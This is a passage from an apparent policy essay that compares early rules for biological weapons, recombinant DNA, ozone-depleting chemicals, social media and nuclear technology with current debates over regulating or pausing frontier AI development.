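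American restraint clearly did not persuade the Soviet Union to give up biological weapons, but it is less clear that it harmed the United States. Soviet biological weapons could not reach the American mainland outside Alaska, and nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. At Sverdlovsk, the Soviet program killed people in its own country. But this is limited reassurance for a government considering pausing AI alone, because Nixon gave up a weapon that his country could do without, whereas people like Aschenbrenner expect AI to overcome even nuclear deterrence.

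### Recombinant DNA: rules without a law

Recombinant DNA technology lets scientists splice genes from one organism into another. In July 1974, a group of biologists led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues everywhere to stop certain experiments, partly because the bacterium they mostly used, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut. Scientists complied. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts how about 150 of them met in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the California coast, and agreed on how to resume.

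Later that year, Donald Fredrickson became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research. In June 1976 he issued guidelines that matched the precautions to the danger, from an ordinary laboratory for harmless organisms to one with airlocks and protective suits for the worst pathogens. The guidelines were not law, but scientists who ignored them could lose NIH funding. Fredrickson recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that he couldn't wait for an environmental review because the Asilomar agreements were "losing their hold on the scientists". A voluntary pause among academics had started to weaken in less than two years, even though far less money was at stake than in AI.

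The guidelines did not bind private laboratories, and a committee of federal agencies concluded in 1977 that only a statute could cover all research. Members of Congress introduced twelve bills and passed none. Several things happened at once to stop them:

- Researchers became less worried. Experts on infection thought the laboratory strain of *E. coli* very unlikely to cause an epidemic, and by 1982 many people believed that the early estimates of risk had been exaggerated, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).
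- Scientists lobbied. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* reports that 137 people at a 1977 conference signed a letter to Congress against the leading bill, from Senator Edward Kennedy.
- Congress disagreed about preemption. Cambridge, Massachusetts, had set up its own committee to check experiments at Harvard and MIT, and legislators fought over whether a federal law should override such local rules.
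- The guidelines made a law seem less necessary, especially once other agencies used their existing powers to extend them to companies.

It is hard to say which of these mattered most. Fredrickson emphasizes the evidence, but he also ran the agency that would have lost control to a new law. The arguments over preemption and voluntary rules were much like those over AI today. But two years of experiments made gene splicing look safer, whereas the attack on Hugging Face gave people a new reason to worry about AI.

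The guidelines also had no procedure for revision. Fredrickson writes that they needed revising within six months, but because of this gap the revised version took effect only in January 1979. It relaxed many precautions and allowed for regular updates. Early rules can go out of date, as people who make the complexity argument for delay point out, but here a revision clause would have solved much of the problem.

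Rivalry with another state delays a government only if its officials believe in it. While American scientists were deciding how carefully to work with genetic techniques, the Soviet Union was secretly using the same techniques to build weapons. Hardly anyone knew about this, so rivalry played almost no part in the American debate and didn't delay the guidelines.

### The ozone layer: a company that changed its mind

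In 1974 two chemists at the University of California proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, were destroying the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont, which made nearly a quarter of the world's supply, asked legislators to wait two or three years for better science and promised to stop production if credible research showed a serious danger. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes what happened next.

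American consumers turned against spray cans, and in 1978 federal agencies banned most CFCs in them under existing laws. European governments mostly didn't follow. By one estimate, DuPont and other American producers lost 20% of the world market because of the ban. The ban is one of the clearest examples of national restraint helping foreign competitors, and it also gave the American companies a reason to want the same rules for everyone.

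Concern then faded, and DuPont stopped paying for research into substitutes. Concern returned in 1985, when British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. By mid-1986 DuPont's own scientists had concluded that growth in CFC production would do significant damage, and its managers expected strict American regulation. In September 1986 the company announced its support for international limits. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol a year later, agreeing to halve production by about the end of the century, and in 1990 they agreed to end it.

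DuPont stood to gain from restrictions on CFCs. CFCs had become barely profitable, and the company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. No customer would pay that while cheap CFCs were available, so the market for substitutes depended on government action. The cost to consumers was small. If a $500 refrigerator contained $2 of CFCs, a tenfold price increase would add $18, or less than 4%. European producers suspected DuPont of secretly making a technical breakthrough, much as critics now suspect Anthropic of wanting rules that burden its rivals.

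The suspicion of DuPont's motives was reasonable, but the treaty was still a good one. DuPont also didn't get everything it wanted. Congress taxed its extra profits and restricted some of the substitutes, and electronics companies learned to clean circuit boards without buying substitutes at all. DuPont's support was also limited. Greenpeace's critical history, *Du Pont*, quotes the company telling Congress in 1987 that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". DuPont preferred a moderate treaty to a strict American law, so the threat of that law was part of why it cooperated.

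The Montreal Protocol's trade rules discouraged countries from staying out. UNEP's *Article 4*, which sets out these rules, required members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. A country that refused to join would lose export customers, and the loss would grow as more countries joined. In terms of the formal models, this changed the payoffs and made restraint the better choice even for a government that cared little about ozone. A similar rule for AI would be harder to enforce, because customs officers can stop a shipment of chemicals but not the download of an open-weight model.

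The producers also cooperated while competing. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) describes how thirteen of them pooled toxicity tests of the substitutes, then raced to sell them first. AI companies that want permission to coordinate could start with something equally narrow, such as shared safety tests, which would worry competition authorities much less than an agreement about when to release models.

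### Social media: a request that Congress did not grant

In March 2019 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, asked governments for new internet rules in four areas: harmful content, elections, privacy, and the right to move one's data between services. He wrote in *Four Ideas to Regulate the Internet* (2019) that if people were starting from scratch, "we wouldn't ask companies to make these judgments alone." His request followed a strict new European privacy law and the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. *Mark Zuckerberg Has Made the Case Against a Fragmented Internet* (Meyer, 2019) called the request a huge shift. A news agency report, *Facebook chief wants 'more active' govt role regulating internet* (2019), described it as an apparent attempt to steer the debate.

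More than seven years later, Congress has passed no general law in any of the four areas, though a 2025 law requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent. Children's safety has come closest to broader regulation. The House passed a package of bills in June 2026 by 267 votes to 117 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). The package left out a duty of care, a general obligation to protect young users from harm, which senators consider essential. A Senate committee unanimously approved its own bill in August, but the two chambers still had to settle their differences (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*).

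Both parties support some form of child protection but, as with AI, have been unable to agree on how strict it should be. Rivalry with China can't explain much of this delay, since rules about children's accounts would do little to help Chinese companies. The difficulty of the subject can't explain much of it either, because the EU passed a broad law on online platforms in 2022.

Congress did act quickly against one social media company, TikTok. In April 2024, less than two months after the bill was introduced, it ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or face a ban. President Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement. Like the chip controls, the TikTok law restricts a rival and leaves American developers free.

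DuPont supported a specific measure, a limit on production, and had a new product to sell once governments adopted it. Facebook instead asked for rules in four broad areas, and strict rules could have hurt its advertising business. The September endorsements of Amodei's essay were more like Facebook's request. Anthropic's November proposals are more like DuPont's in their detail, but Anthropic has no substitute product that would gain a market from a new law.

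### What went with early rules

| Case | Rival state | Could others check? | What governments did | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | Soviet Union | Only with inspectors inside the country | US domestic law; no international control | 1 year for the US law; 22 years from Baruch's plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Biological weapons | Soviet Union | Barely | US gave them up; treaty without inspections | About 6 months for the US decision; over 2 more years for the treaty |
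| Recombinant DNA | Not part of the debate | Yes, for funded research | Federal guidelines, no statute | 2 years |
| Ozone | Mainly commercial rivals in Europe | Yes, with few large producers | US ban on most spray-can uses; treaty | 4 years for the ban; 13 for the treaty |
| Social media | China, in the case of TikTok | Partly | No general federal law | Over 7 years so far |

Officials moved fastest when they already had the power to act. Nixon could end a military program because he commanded the military, the NIH could attach conditions to its own grants, and federal agencies could ban CFCs in spray cans without waiting for Congress. The Atomic Energy Act is the exception because Congress had to pass it, but few companies stood to lose from it because the government already owned nearly everything it covered. For AI, the nearest equivalent to the NIH's grant conditions would be safety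 conditions on government contracts, but these would be weaker because the leading companies have many other customers.

Governments also found restraint easier when they had something to use instead. Nuclear weapons took the place of biological ones, and new refrigerants replaced CFCs. A company that delays a more capable model has no such replacement. This probably makes limits on the pace of AI harder to pass than any of the successful rules in the table.

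Verification mattered much more for agreements between countries than for domestic rules. The Baruch Plan failed partly over inspections, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no provision for inspections, failed to restrain the Soviet Union. Within the United States, the NIH could ask laboratories about their work, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 didn't need Soviet cooperation.

These patterns are suggestive at best. Five cases are too few to separate the effects of four or five conditions that often occurred together. People also remember these cases because of how they ended, and a less famous technology that governments regulated early for no good reason, or ignored without any harm, might suggest the opposite. Outcomes can also be ambiguous. Recombinant DNA research caused no epidemic, which could mean that the guidelines worked or that they were hardly needed.

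The AI case is also very recent. There was no treaty three months after DuPont changed its position and no law three months after Zuckerberg's article, so the request that succeeded looked much the same at that stage as the one that failed.

### How far AI resembles nuclear weapons

People often compare AI with nuclear weapons. The comparison works much better for bargaining between states than for domestic regulation. With both technologies, states have to settle whether the leader gives up its advantage before or after its rival accepts inspections.

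Governments built the bomb, so an American president could have halted the work by canceling a program. Private companies build frontier AI, and stopping one generally requires a law, which the company can lobby against or challenge in court. AI companies also have far more money at stake than the bomb's contractors did. DuPont built the reactors that made plutonium for the bomb during the Second World War for a fee of one dollar, while Anthropic's new shareholders expect a return on the billions they invested. Bomb material had only one customer, but hospitals, banks and factories now use AI, so limiting it would burden many people who have no part in developing it.

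Nuclear activity also became easier to detect. American aircraft detected the 1949 Soviet test from particles in the air, and satellites and seismic stations later let each side monitor the other without inspectors on the ground. A training run leaves no such trace and is easy to mistake for ordinary data-center work. In this respect AI is closer to biological weapons, since Soviet bioweapons laboratories could pass for civilian research institutes.

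The best remaining parallel is between chips and uranium. The planners of 1946 wanted to control uranium partly because they thought it was rare. By the 1950s prospectors had found much more of it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, never got the ownership of mines that the planners had proposed. Advanced chips are scarce today and few companies can make them, but better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, which has much the same effect as finding more uranium.
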